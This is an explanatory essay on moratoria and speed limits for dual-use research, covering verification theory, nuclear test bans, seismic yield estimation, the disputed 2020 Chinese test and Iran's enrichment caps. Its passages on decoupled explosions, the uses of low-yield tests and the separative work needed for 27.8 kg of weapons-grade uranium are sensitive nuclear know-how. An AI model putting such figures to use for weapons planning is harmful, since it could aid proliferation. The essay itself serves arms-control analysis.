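# Moratoria and speed limits on dual-use research, and the quantities used to check them

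## What makes a limit on research checkable

Dual-use research produces results that can be used both for beneficial purposes and for weapons or other serious harm. Work on nuclear fission can lead to a power station or a bomb, and work on a virus can lead to a vaccine or a more dangerous strain. Since the mid-twentieth century, states, funders and scientists have several times agreed to stop or slow such research, in fields including nuclear explosions and gene splicing. More recently, researchers and officials have extended the idea to training AI models.

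Some of these limits are moratoria, which are agreed or imposed temporary stops to a defined activity. Others are speed limits, which let the activity continue but cap its scale, level or rate. The United States and the Soviet Union set a speed limit when they capped their underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, the energy released by 150,000 tonnes of TNT. Each government worried about the other's progress in weapons, which no instrument can measure, so they capped yield, the energy of an explosion, as a proxy quantity. A proxy quantity is something measurable that stands in for the danger the parties care about. The threshold is the value of the proxy quantity at which a duty or ban begins, in this case 150 kilotons. Verification is how one party checks that another keeps to the limit.

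The fit between proxy and danger is always loose. A weapon designer may learn a good deal from a small explosion and little from a large one, so a state can obey a cap on yield and still advance. Five questions bring out how well a given limit works:

1. What does the limit slow? It may apply to an experiment, to the production of a material, or to the use of a machine.
2. Which quantity marks the limit, and how closely does it follow the danger?
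3. Who measures that quantity, and with what error?
4. How can a party avoid the limit, whether by secret cheating or by lawful routes around it?
5. What happened? A limit that lasted may have worked, or nobody may have wanted to exceed it.

### Measurement error

Measurement error matters as much as the threshold, as an invented example shows. Suppose a treaty caps some activity at 100 units. The inspectors' instrument gives readings that scatter around the true value in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 units, so about two readings in three fall within 10 units of the truth. The inspectors must choose a trigger, the reading above which they accuse the other side of a violation.

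| Spread of the instrument | Trigger | Chance of accusing an honest party at exactly 100 | Chance of missing a violator at 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 units | 100 | 50% | 2.3% |
| 10 units | 110 | 16% | 16% |
| 10 units | 120 | 2.3% | 50% |
| 5 units | 110 | 2.3% | 2.3% |

Moving the trigger reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other, while a better instrument reduces both. An honest state's risk of being falsely accused also grows with the number of activities it carries out. With the original instrument and the trigger at 120, a state that carries out twenty activities at exactly 100 units still has a 37% chance of at least one false accusation. It can protect itself by staying well under the cap, but then it gives up activity that the treaty allows.

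Inspectors can reduce random scatter by averaging several independent readings, but averaging does not remove a bias the readings share. If the instrument reads 10 units too high for one country, the chance of a false accusation at the trigger of 120 rises from 2.3% to 16%.

Small violations usually go undetected. With the trigger at 120, a state at 105 units escapes detection 93% of the time, so the parties have to decide in advance how large a breach they can tolerate. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) cites a 1932 paper in which the British Admiralty judged that spies could not catch a small excess in warship tonnage, which hardly mattered, but would readily catch a large one. Coe and Vaynman also note that a deal is harder to sustain when false accusations are more likely, because a state that complies may be punished anyway.

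### Drift and displacement

Threshold drift is the change in what a fixed threshold permits as methods improve. Suppose a rule caps an input at 100 units, and the input needed for a given result halves every two years as methods improve. After six years, 100 units achieve what 800 would have achieved at the start, so a cap that once blocked dangerous work now allows it. The parties can lower the cap on a schedule, which requires them to agree on the rate of improvement, or they can cap the result itself, which is usually harder to measure. How easy a limit is to check can also change. *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe's 2023 study of arms control across modern weapons, describes how American intelligence in the 1960s could identify the purpose of Soviet satellites with some confidence. By the 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, which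 made the spacecraft's purpose harder to identify.

Displacement occurs when effort moves from a limited activity to an unlimited one. The Washington and London naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 capped the tonnage and guns of large warships. The great powers spent less on these ships for over a decade, but Coe and Vaynman observe that other forms of arming continued. This pattern is consistent with displacement, but it does not establish that money saved on battleships paid for aircraft. Showing displacement also requires measuring the unlimited activity, and treaties that limit only one quantity seldom provide for this.

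### Inspection and military secrets

Rivals have a strong reason to want limits. Military forces cost about $2.7 trillion in 2016, or 2.2% of world output, and two states could in principle agree to the outcome an arms race would produce and save the money. Yet Vaynman, in *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), counts only about 225 arms control agreements since 1713. The usual explanation is that states fear secret cheating. Coe and Vaynman consider this incomplete, because a state can prove its compliance by letting the other side inspect it. A full explanation also has to account for why states so seldom allow enough inspection.

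Their model has two states. One may arm in secret. The other watches, and can respond with war, sanctions or weapons of its own. The state that might cheat compares what it would gain with what it would lose if caught, and it keeps to a deal only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here k is the cost of one attempt at arming and λ is the chance that the attempt succeeds. G is what the state gains from being armed, compared with what it would get if the deal collapsed. S is the surplus the deal creates compared with collapse, τ is the chance that the watching state detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded, and δ discounts the future. The right side is the temptation to cheat. The left side is the most that the watching state can withhold, multiplied by the chance that it discovers the cheating, either because the new weapon exists and becomes known or because it catches the attempt.

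It follows that τ has a minimum, which rises with the speed of arming and with the military value of success. Coe and Vaynman conclude that holding a capable state to a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than holding it to zero, because a few hidden weapons shift the balance far more when no other state has any. This suggests that a speed limit could need less monitoring than a ban, but a ban has a practical advantage, since inspectors who find any activity have found a violation and need not measure its size.

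Spies and satellites can sometimes provide the minimum level of detection a deal needs, and then no inspectors are required. Otherwise, the state being checked must admit inspectors, who see more than the weapon in question. They may learn the layout of a base, the state of other forces or the habits of a ruler's bodyguard, all of which would help the watching state in a conflict. Past a certain degree of openness, the watching state would do better to exploit what it has learned than to honour the deal. The inspected state foresees this and refuses. If the minimum level of detection requires more openness than this limit allows, no deal exists, even though both sides would prefer one. Without the limit on openness, the model always yields a deal, however great the temptation to cheat.

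Coe and Vaynman test the argument in three settings. Between the world wars, the great powers limited capital ships, which took years to build in open shipyards, but failed to limit land and air forces, which could draw on conscripts and civilian aircraft factories. Inspecting those forces was feasible. Allied supervisors had done it in Germany under the Treaty of Versailles, and the British and French governments both thought it had worked. But Britain would not accept inspection at home, partly because inspectors would have discovered how low its stocks of war material had fallen.

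In Iraq after 1991, Saddam Hussein's government obstructed inspections even though it had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996. Most of the obstruction concerned presidential palaces and the Special Security Office, an agency that hid weapons work and also guarded Saddam. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams, and the United States was trying to bring the regime down.

The 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet land-based intermediate-range missiles shows that there is a limit to how much inspection a country will accept. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections anywhere and at any time, but later concluded that it could not accept its own proposal. In the second round, the negotiators agreed to access to one production plant, with a sensor that could detect whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing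 the design of the permitted ones.

The historical detail is persuasive about these cases, but it is weaker evidence of how often the trade-off is decisive. Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in their three settings make up almost 40% of world military spending over two centuries, and infer that the trade-off explains a substantial portion of all failures to control arms. But spending measures the size of the arms races, not the number of negotiations that failed because of the trade-off.

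The main objection is that states must be willing to accept limits before verification can matter. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, argues that the great powers today are not seriously open to a deal, because their leaders do not see great harm in having none and because a government that looks eager invites demands for political concessions. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, doubts that hostile states will limit capabilities they consider critical. It adds that the US government tends to overlook violations to protect the negotiating process. If that is right, it weakens the theory, since detection deters violations only when somebody acts on it. John Maurer, in *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), points out that governments negotiate for advantage as well as for disarmament or stability.

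Coe and Vaynman reply that even a government bent on superiority should want it at the lowest cost. This reply depends on their model's assumption that both sides know all its parameters, including how each would fare in a conflict. Two governments that each expect to win an arms race may find no terms that suit both. The missile treaty does not settle the dispute, because the Soviet leadership accepted inspections largely after deciding that its generals were hiding waste and incompetence rather than real secrets, and a leadership that wanted a deal had reason to reach that conclusion. In her later book, Vaynman gives politics a larger role. She argues that upheaval inside a rival state makes its intentions less certain, which makes agreements more likely even when the costs of monitoring stay the same.

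### Telling military from civilian use

The trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others, and Vaynman and Volpe try to explain why. They observe that almost all technology is dual use to some degree, so the label alone predicts little. Their explanation relies on two properties.

Distinguishability is how easy it is to tell military from civilian use of a technology. It depends on the technology's physical form, whether military and civilian versions follow the same path of development, how their owners deploy them, and how quickly one can be converted into the other. When distinguishability is low, a violation can pass as civilian work, so the parties need more monitoring. Integration is how widely a technology is used across the armed forces and the civilian economy. When integration is high, an inspector who comes to check one item also sees much else, including trade secrets,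 which limits how open the parties can be.

| | Narrow range of uses | Wide range of uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles after 1970: agreements with a mix of checks | Warships, aircraft: agreements that rely on intelligence or restricted inspection |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspection | Cyber weapons, recent drones, spacecraft after 1970: talks or proposals, no agreement |

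Vaynman and Volpe apply the scheme to 24 weapon technologies in 29 historical episodes. By their own grading, 23 episodes support the theory strongly, one supports it moderately, and five neither support nor contradict it. The most telling comparison is between two negotiations that the United States and the Soviet Union held in the same period. In June 1979 they signed their second strategic arms agreement, which limited missiles, but in the same years their talks on banning anti-satellite weapons stalled. Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans insisted that it was a civilian craft but struggled to find a way to prove it. Two further rounds of talks in the 1980s also failed. In a 1984 report to Congress, the Reagan administration gave both of the theory's reasons: many ordinary spacecraft could attack satellites, and inspections close enough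 to rule this out would disclose too much.

The weak point is that other causes change at the same time as the two properties, so Vaynman and Volpe had to judge which mattered. For example, the superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but succeeded in the early 1970s. Vaynman and Volpe credit a change in the missiles. Earlier ones had shared boosters and launch pads with space rockets, while later ones sat in hardened silos that no space programme used. Vaynman, writing with Coe, instead credits better reconnaissance satellites. Both changes happened within a few years, so this case alone cannot show which one led to the agreement.

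The 29 episodes Vaynman and Volpe study exclude components such as microprocessors, technologies that merely improve other weapons, and the means of production. They concede that most of these would count as hard to distinguish and widely used, and that states may have had little to gain from limiting them. They still conclude that controls on military AI face insurmountable challenges, although they describe AI as an enabling technology for many other capabilities, which is close to what they excluded. Their forecast may be right, but none of the episodes tests it directly. They suggest that states might instead regulate behaviour whose effects others can observe, and accept that a response would then come only after the damage.

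Vaynman and Volpe's forecast also concerns limits that require an inspector to find out what an AI system is for. To check a cap on a research input, an inspector needs to know only how much of it a laboratory used, whatever the purpose. Even when a technology's military and civilian uses are hard to distinguish, they find that states have reached agreements by restricting only activities that could be observed. The Geneva Protocol of 1925, for example, prohibited the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but not their development.

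## Nuclear explosions: from a 150-kiloton limit to a total ban

States test nuclear weapons to learn whether a new design works, whether an old one is still reliable, and whether a warhead could explode accidentally in a crash or fire. Rombach (2026), in *China's Secret Nuclear Tests*, counts 1,054 American tests between 1945 and 1992, 715 Soviet tests and 45 Chinese tests. A limit on testing denies weapon designers this evidence but does not remove existing warheads. For decades, negotiators used yield as the proxy quantity, and states checked it mainly with seismometers.

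### From the first moratorium to the 150-kiloton cap

The first pause began in the autumn of 1958. That summer, Western and Soviet-bloc scientists had met in Geneva and agreed that about 180 listening posts could monitor a ban on explosions down to about five kilotons. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union then stopped testing while their diplomats negotiated, but they signed nothing and built none of the posts. New American data soon indicated that underground explosions gave weaker signals than the Geneva scientists had assumed, so more earthquakes could be mistaken for explosions. American physicists also calculated that setting off a bomb in a large cavity would muffle the blast. In February 1960 the United States retreated from a full ban and proposed to prohibit only those underground tests that registered above seismic magnitude 4.75.

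The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961 with hardly any warning, and the United States followed two weeks later. In October the Soviet Union exploded the largest bomb in history, at about 50 megatons. The moratorium had covered explosions but not preparations, so either side could get ready to test during it.

Negotiations then stalled over inspections. By early 1963 the United States wanted about seven visits a year to the sites of suspicious tremors on Soviet soil, and the Soviet Union offered two or three. The two governments and Britain settled for the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Distant instruments could detect explosions there, so the treaty needed no inspectors. It reduced fallout, but much of the testing moved underground. *30 years later* (Hall, 2026) connects the ban with protests over the damage to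 health and the environment, and notes that the nuclear-weapon states used underground tests to continue developing new weapons.

In July 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which capped the yield of underground weapon tests at 150 kilotons, ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. A companion treaty of 1976 put the same cap on explosions for peaceful purposes such as excavation, so that neither country could get around the first treaty by calling a weapon test peaceful. The cap was high enough that both countries kept developing new types of warhead. They also agreed not to count one or two slight, unintended breaches a year as violations, because designers cannot predict the yield of an experimental device exactly.

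Under the 1974 treaty, the two sides would exchange geological data and the yields of selected past tests, but only after ratification. The US Senate did not approve the treaty until 1990. Both governments said they would respect the cap in the meantime, so for well over a decade each had to check the other's compliance without the data that would have made checking accurate.

### How a seismogram gives a yield

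An underground explosion sends compressional waves through the Earth, and stations thousands of kilometres away record them. Seismologists convert the size of the waves, usually at a period of about one second, into a magnitude, m. To relate magnitude to yield, they take explosions whose yields they already know, plot magnitude against the logarithm of yield, and fit a straight line:

m = a + b log₁₀(Y)

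Y is the yield in kilotons. The constant a is the magnitude of a one-kiloton explosion, and b is the increase in magnitude when the yield grows tenfold. Solving the formula for Y gives the yield of an explosion of magnitude m as Y = 10^((m − a)/b).

The constants differ between test sites for two main reasons. Hard, wet rock turns more of an explosion's energy into seismic waves than dry, porous rock does. The waves also travel through the upper mantle, which is hot beneath Nevada and absorbs much of their energy. The main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, stands on older and colder ground where the waves lose less energy, so an explosion there registers as larger abroad than an equal one in Nevada.

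The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, reproduce constants that the Russian geophysicist Vitaly Adushkin gave in 1996 for explosions in good contact with the rock.

| Test site | a | b | Magnitude of a 150-kiloton test | Yield inferred from magnitude 6.126 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nevada | 3.87 | 0.86 | 5.741 | about 420 kilotons |
| Semipalatinsk | 4.45 | 0.77 | 6.126 | 150 kilotons |

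Suppose the Soviet Union explodes 150 kilotons at Semipalatinsk. The logarithm of 150 is 2.176, so the magnitude is 4.45 + 0.77 × 2.176 = 6.126. An American analyst who uses the Nevada constants calculates (6.126 − 3.87)/0.86 = 2.623, and 10 to the power 2.623 is about 420. A lawful test therefore appears to be 2.8 times its actual size. Another published set of constants, 3.92 and 0.81 for Nevada and 4.45 and 0.75 for Semipalatinsk, gives about 470 kilotons for the same test.

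More stations would not have corrected this mistake, because the offset of almost 0.4 magnitude units between the two sites biases all of them equally. Averaging sixteen stations with independent errors would reduce only the random scatter, from about 0.2 for a single station (a factor of 1.8 in yield at Semipalatinsk) to 0.05 (about 16%).

The American proposal of 1960 limited magnitude itself, which would have avoided converting magnitude to yield but treated the two countries unequally. Using Adushkin's constants, a limit of magnitude 4.75 allows explosions of about 10.5 kilotons in Nevada and 2.5 at Semipalatinsk.

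### The dispute over Soviet tests

American seismologists knew the declassified yields of many Nevada explosions but the yields of almost no Soviet ones. When they applied the Nevada relation between seismic magnitude and yield to Soviet tests, some appeared to exceed 150 kilotons, and in 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a number of Soviet tests were a likely violation of the treaty. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, argued that the claims of cheating were incorrect because they did not properly allow for the geological differences between the sites.

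Both sides of the argument accepted that the sites differed, but they disagreed about how large a correction to make. Without Soviet yields, they had to estimate it indirectly, for example from slower surface waves that lose less energy in the mantle. Even within the Soviet test field, one later analysis found an offset of 0.07 magnitude units between two areas, enough to shift an inferred yield by 23%. The choice of curve for Semipalatinsk also matters close to the cap, where the second decimal place of a constant could decide whether a test appeared to exceed the limit slightly. A magnitude of 6.2 gives about 187 kilotons with Adushkin's constants, but about 150 on a curve with constants of 4.48 and 0.79 that includes yields published by Soviet scientists in 1989. The two curves use magnitudes calculated in slightly different ways, which may account for part of this gap.

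The solution was to measure yield at the test site. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, Soviet specialists measured an American explosion in Nevada on 17 August, and American specialists measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. The American method used a cable in a hole close to the nuclear device. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread through the rock, and electronics at the surface measured how fast the cable shortened. A stronger explosion drives a faster shock wave, so this speed gives the yield directly if the properties of the rock are known. The measurement also improves later seismic estimates, because once a test's yield and magnitude are known, a = m − b log₁₀(Y) gives the missing constant for the surrounding area. A later seismic analysis put the Soviet explosion at 112 kilotons.

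The method brought foreign technicians and their instruments within metres of a secret device, which raises the problem Coe and Vaynman describe of inspectors learning too much. The negotiators reduced this problem by letting the host fit equipment that stopped the cables from carrying other information. The method also works only on explosions that the host has announced, so it can be used to check compliance with a cap but not to find secret tests.

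In 1990 the two governments added a protocol that allowed on-site measurement of tests planned above 50 kilotons, and the treaty entered into force that December. Rombach attributes the long delay to allegations of cheating and mutual distrust, and reports that each country conducted about 300 more underground tests in the meantime. The Soviet Union had carried out its last test in October, so by the time the 150-kiloton cap could be verified accurately, there were almost no tests left to check.

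### Why the negotiators chose zero

The Soviet Union, Britain and the United States stopped testing between 1990 and 1992. The American pause began with an act of Congress that still allowed up to 15 more tests, but President Clinton chose not to use them. According to Rombach, the act also contained a clause, still in force, that lets the United States resume testing if another state tests. Talks on a complete ban opened in Geneva in January 1994. Hall recounts that the talks came under strain when France and China announced that they needed more tests before stopping. France finished its series in January 1996 and China in July.

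The five nuclear-weapon states at first wanted the ban to allow very small explosions, and each favoured a size that suited its own laboratories. American officials had in mind a few pounds of TNT equivalent, French officials hundreds of tonnes, and the others amounts in between. Any single limit would have favoured some weapon programmes over others, and states without nuclear weapons saw little point in a test ban that still allowed some tests. In August 1995 France and the United States backed a limit of zero, and the other three followed. According to Rombach, the final treaty sets no minimum yield in order to avoid loopholes.

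A small permitted yield would also have been very hard to measure. The present monitoring system can identify explosions of about 500 tonnes, which is about 275,000 times four pounds. Fresh fission products leaking from a test site would be evidence of a violation under a total ban, but if small explosions were legal, they would not show a violation until somebody established how large the explosion had been.

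The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) prohibits "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". The Geneva conference worked by consensus and India blocked agreement, so supporters took the text to the United Nations General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September 1996.

Under what American officials call the zero-yield standard, an experiment may split atoms as long as it stays subcritical, meaning that each fission causes fewer than one further fission on average and the chain reaction dies out. If this average, k, exceeds 1, the reaction is supercritical and grows, and the experiment is a prohibited explosion. With k at 1.1, a hundred generations of fission multiply the reaction rate by almost 14,000, but with k at 1.01, fifty generations multiply it by only 1.6. An experiment with k just above 1 may therefore release hardly more energy than one with k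 just below 1, and seismometers could not detect the difference.

*Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls the line between what is permitted and what is banned more political than technical, and notes that the negotiators left it undefined in the treaty. *The CTBT at 30* (2026), from the Arms Control Association, an American group that campaigns for the treaty, says all five nuclear-weapon states understand the ban to cover any self-sustaining chain reaction. A shared understanding may be enough to settle what the rule is, but it doesn't give outside observers a quantity they can measure.

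### What the monitoring system can detect

The treaty's International Monitoring System will have 337 stations and laboratories when complete, and more than 90% of them already operate. They record seismic waves, underwater sound, very low-pitched sound in the air, and radioactive particles and gases. According to the CTBTO (2026), the Vienna organisation that runs it, the system can detect nuclear explosions of about 500 tonnes or more, roughly 3% of the Hiroshima yield. In *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям*, Chernenko's autumn 2026 interview for the Russian newspaper Kommersant, CTBTO head Robert Floyd said the original design goal was 1,000 tonnes. He expects further improvement, but said the system was not designed to register explosions close to zero and never will.

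The main trial of the system was North Korea's six nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017, all of which it detected. This is good evidence that the system would detect a state openly developing a bomb of ordinary size. It is much weaker evidence that the system would detect concealed tests, because North Korea used one known site and announced its tests.

The same tests gave seismologists a way to look for weaker signals. In waveform cross-correlation, an analyst slides the recording of a past explosion along the continuous record from the same station, looking for a stretch with a matching shape. This can reveal a signal too faint to notice by itself. *Remote monitoring of weak aftershock activity with waveform cross correlation* (2016) describes an aftershock, detected with this technique, that occurred about two days after North Korea's test of September 2016, and reports a detection limit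 of about magnitude 2 for the nearest stations.

The technique needs a recording of an earlier event in almost the same place, so it works best at old test sites. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) cites an estimate by two experts at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory that it could reveal new explosions at known sites down to a few tons or less. But a faint signal at an old site may still come from an earthquake or a chemical blast rather than a nuclear explosion.

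A state could also weaken the seismic signal by setting off the explosion in a large underground cavity, a method seismologists call decoupling. An ordinary underground test crushes the surrounding rock and drives strong waves outward, but in a large cavity the hot gas spreads its pressure over a much greater area of wall and pushes the rock more gently. Liang, citing a 2012 National Academies study, reports that the strongest effect on record was a 70-fold reduction in apparent yield, in a salt dome, and that rock would allow a 20- to 40-fold reduction.

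In theory, a factor of 20 would bring a ten-kiloton test down to the system's 500-tonne limit. But the cavity has to grow with the yield, and both the digging and any escaping gas could reveal the test. NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026) gives a more cautious range for what a large cavity might hide, from hundreds of tons to perhaps a kiloton.

Tests in this range can be useful to weapon designers, according to the 2012 study.

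| Yield | Possible uses of a test |
|---|---|
| Just above the critical point | Safety checks; some questions about design codes; confirming some simple fission designs |
| Under 100 tons | Safety checks; developing low-yield fission weapons without fusion boosting |
| 100 tons to 1 kiloton | Improving implosion designs and confirming some untested ones; proof tests of compact weapons |

To cover the gap below 500 tonnes, the treaty provides for on-site inspections, in which an international team searches the area of a suspicious event. These inspections can take place only once the treaty enters into force. In autumn 2026, about 250 experts from more than 60 countries, including Russia, rehearsed one in Namibia.

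### The accusation over June 2020

This gap is at issue in a dispute over China. On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, an American under-secretary of state, accused China of conducting a nuclear explosion on 22 June 2020 and of using decoupling to hide it. He also said China was preparing tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. A colleague, Christopher Yeaw, later said that a monitoring-system station in Kazakhstan had recorded the 2020 event at magnitude 2.75. China called the accusation groundless and a pretext for the United States to resume testing.

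Floyd first said that the system had detected no event on that day consistent with a nuclear test explosion. China's ambassador in Vienna cited this as a refutation, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026). On 17 February Floyd added that the system had recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart, and the CTBTO explained that they were far below 500 tonnes and that these data alone could not establish their cause. The second statement does not withdraw the first, but it weakens China's use of it, because the system cannot rule out explosions too small for it to identify, such as one of ten tonnes.

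Rombach thinks the accusation should be taken seriously. He reports an American estimate of ten tons for the apparent yield. (The Semipalatinsk curve gives about six tonnes for magnitude 2.75, but it was drawn from much larger yields at a different site.) If a cavity had muffled the explosion by a factor of 20 to 40, the true yield would have been 200 to 400 tons, more than the chemical explosions in permitted weapons experiments. He thinks the second signal may have been the cavity collapsing.

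The argument is weakest where it multiplies the yield. That step is valid only if there was a cavity, and the main reason to suppose there was one is the suspicion of a nuclear test. Without a cavity, ten tons is an unremarkable size for a chemical explosion. The recorded positions of the two events are also about 60 kilometres apart, whereas a cavity would collapse where the explosion had been. Location errors could account for the difference, but they would also make it hard to tie the events to the test site.

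Analysts also disagree about where the event occurred. Rombach places it beneath the Lop Nur test site, while *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026), from the Japanese research institute JIIA, puts the CTBTO's coordinates well over a hundred kilometres from the site. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological foundation, found strong compressional waves, which are consistent with an explosion, but Liang quotes its warning that earthquakes can produce the same pattern when only one good station records them. NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the accusation.

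Yeaw declined to say when NPR asked whether the United States had intelligence beyond the public seismic readings, so it may have other evidence. Satellite images show new tunnels, boreholes and roads at Lop Nur, but Rombach notes similar construction at the American and Russian sites. Data from China's own stations might have helped, since nearby instruments pick up much weaker signals, but the State Department complained in 2020 that China was blocking access to it, according to PISM (2026), the Polish Institute of International Affairs. The public evidence does not establish whether China broke the ban, and nobody can demand an inspection because the treaty is not in force.

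### Simulation and subcritical experiments

With nuclear explosions banned, laboratories now study warheads through computer simulation, X-ray experiments and subcritical tests, in which chemical explosives compress nuclear material without starting a self-sustaining reaction. The United States carries out subcritical tests in an underground laboratory at its Nevada site. Laboratories check their simulations against data from old nuclear explosions, so the ban most restricts the states that tested least. Rombach argues that China, with 45 tests and poorer instruments, has more to gain from new explosions than the United States does, and that the United States would lose most if all states resumed testing.

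The limit has stayed at zero since 1996, but better computers and instruments let designers learn more without crossing it, which is a kind of threshold drift. American supporters of renewed testing doubt that these tools are enough, because the plutonium in old warheads is ageing and the country is modernising its arsenal.

The permitted experiments also make checking harder, since they take place at former test sites and can resemble forbidden ones from outside. Most proposals would therefore put a measuring device near the experiment. In 2023 Jill Hruby, then head of the agency that runs the American weapons laboratories, suggested that the United States, Russia and China observe each other's subcritical experiments with radiation detectors. *Machine learning inference of fission yields from gamma spectroscopy* (2026) proposes measuring gamma rays from the steel vessel's walls and the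 debris left inside it. These measurements can indicate both the yield and how close the reaction came to the critical point.

*Neutrino monitoring of explosions for excluding fission yield* (2026) suggests a less intrusive check. A fission explosion emits a burst of neutrinos, particles that pass through almost anything. A detector could check for them to confirm that an explosion at a declared place and time was not nuclear, without exposing the details of the experiment. None of these methods helps with an experiment the host keeps secret, and all of them require the host's consent. When the Biden administration invited observers from the other nuclear-weapon states to Nevada, China and Russia declined.

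### The moratorium in late 2026

By autumn 2026, 188 states had signed the CTBT and 179 had ratified it, the latest being Tonga in July. The treaty enters into force only when all 44 listed states with nuclear capabilities have ratified it, and nine have not. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* lists them: the United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified; India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed; and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48, partly because of doubts about verification.

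Although the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is not in force, states have mostly behaved as if it were. They conducted more than 2,000 nuclear tests in the half-century before the treaty and fewer than a dozen in the three decades since, with all of the confirmed recent tests carried out by India, Pakistan and North Korea. The treaty does not explain the whole decline, because four of the five established nuclear powers had already paused testing before its text existed. But it set a common rule and established a monitoring network that makes a large secret test very unlikely to go undetected.

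On 30 October 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would resume nuclear testing "on an equal basis" with other countries, and accused Russia and China of testing, which both deny. His energy secretary soon played the announcement down. Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, replied that Russia would test only if the United States did so first, AP reported. The United States and Russia have thus each made their restraint conditional on the other's. This is risky under a zero limit, because instruments cannot settle every accusation of testing.

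Under a Clinton-era directive, resuming nuclear explosions would take the United States six to ten months of preparation for a basic test with few instruments, 24 to 36 months for a fully instrumented one, and up to five years for a test of a new weapon. The Arms Control Association saw no active American steps towards a nuclear explosion in 2026, but believes the White House is still exploring its options.

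On 30 September 2026 the American weapons agency set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada to improve its ability to detect low-yield nuclear tests. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that the experiment imitated a decoupled, or muffled, explosion. It should provide better data on such explosions, but other governments still have to trust that the blast was chemical. In November Trump met Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen, where they promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (Reuters, 2026) reports that they set no timetable and announced no plans for arms-control talks.

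## Uranium enrichment: caps on purity, stockpile and centrifuge research in the Iran deal

Natural uranium is mostly uranium-238 and only about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction in most reactors and in uranium bombs. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, usually to 3–5% for a power reactor and to about 90% for a weapon. The standard machine for both is the gas centrifuge, a cylinder that spins uranium hexafluoride gas at high speed. Heavier molecules drift towards the wall, which leaves the gas near the axis slightly richer in uranium-235. Each centrifuge adds very little enrichment, so engineers connect many in a cascade, where each stage passes its enriched gas to the next.

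A plant that makes reactor fuel can also make bomb material if its operators run the product through the centrifuges again, so an inspector cannot tell what a running centrifuge is for. Limits on enrichment therefore restrict how many centrifuges a state has, how pure it makes the uranium and how much enriched uranium it keeps.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites, measures nuclear material in "significant quantities". According to *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, the agency defines one as roughly the amount from which somebody might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in processing. A table from the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, lists it as 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235) and 75 kg in less enriched uranium.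 At 90% purity, 27.8 kg of uranium contains 25 kg of uranium-235.

### The limits agreed in 2015

In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union to limit its nuclear work in return for relief from sanctions. The technical terms are in *Annex I*, published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), and most of their time limits are counted from January 2016.

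| Activity | Limit | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Purity | 3.67% uranium-235 | 15 years |
| Stockpile | 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride at up to 3.67%, or the equivalent | 15 years |
| Centrifuges enriching uranium at Natanz | 5,060 of the first-generation type, the IR-1 | 10 years |
| Uranium enrichment at the underground Fordow plant | None | 15 years |
| Research on advanced centrifuges | Restricted by type, number and date | Mostly 10 years |

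About a third of the mass of uranium hexafluoride is fluorine, so the stockpile cap allowed about 203 kg of uranium. That amount contained 7.4 kg of uranium-235, less than a third of a significant quantity. The parties exempted Russian fuel assemblies for Russian-supplied reactors from the cap, as well as fuel made in Iran if a technical group agreed that nobody could readily turn it back into gas.

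### Separative work and breakout time

Breakout time is the estimated time a state needs to produce enough weapons-grade material for one bomb. Analysts calculate it using separative work, a measure of how much enrichment a job requires, expressed in separative work units (SWU).

An enrichment plant takes in a mass F of uranium, the feed, and turns it into a mass P of product and a mass T of waste. The total mass and the mass of uranium-235 must both balance, so F = P + T and F·x_F = P·x_P + T·x_T, where each x is the fraction of uranium-235. The separative work is

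W = P·V(x_P) + T·V(x_T) − F·V(x_F), with V(x) = (2x − 1) ln[x/(1 − x)]

W is in SWU when masses are in kilograms. Suppose a plant makes 27.8 kg of 90% uranium from natural uranium and leaves 0.3% uranium-235 in the waste. The balances give about 6,060 kg of feed and 6,035 kg of waste. V is 1.758 for the product, 5.771 for the waste and 4.869 for the feed, so W is about 5,360 SWU.

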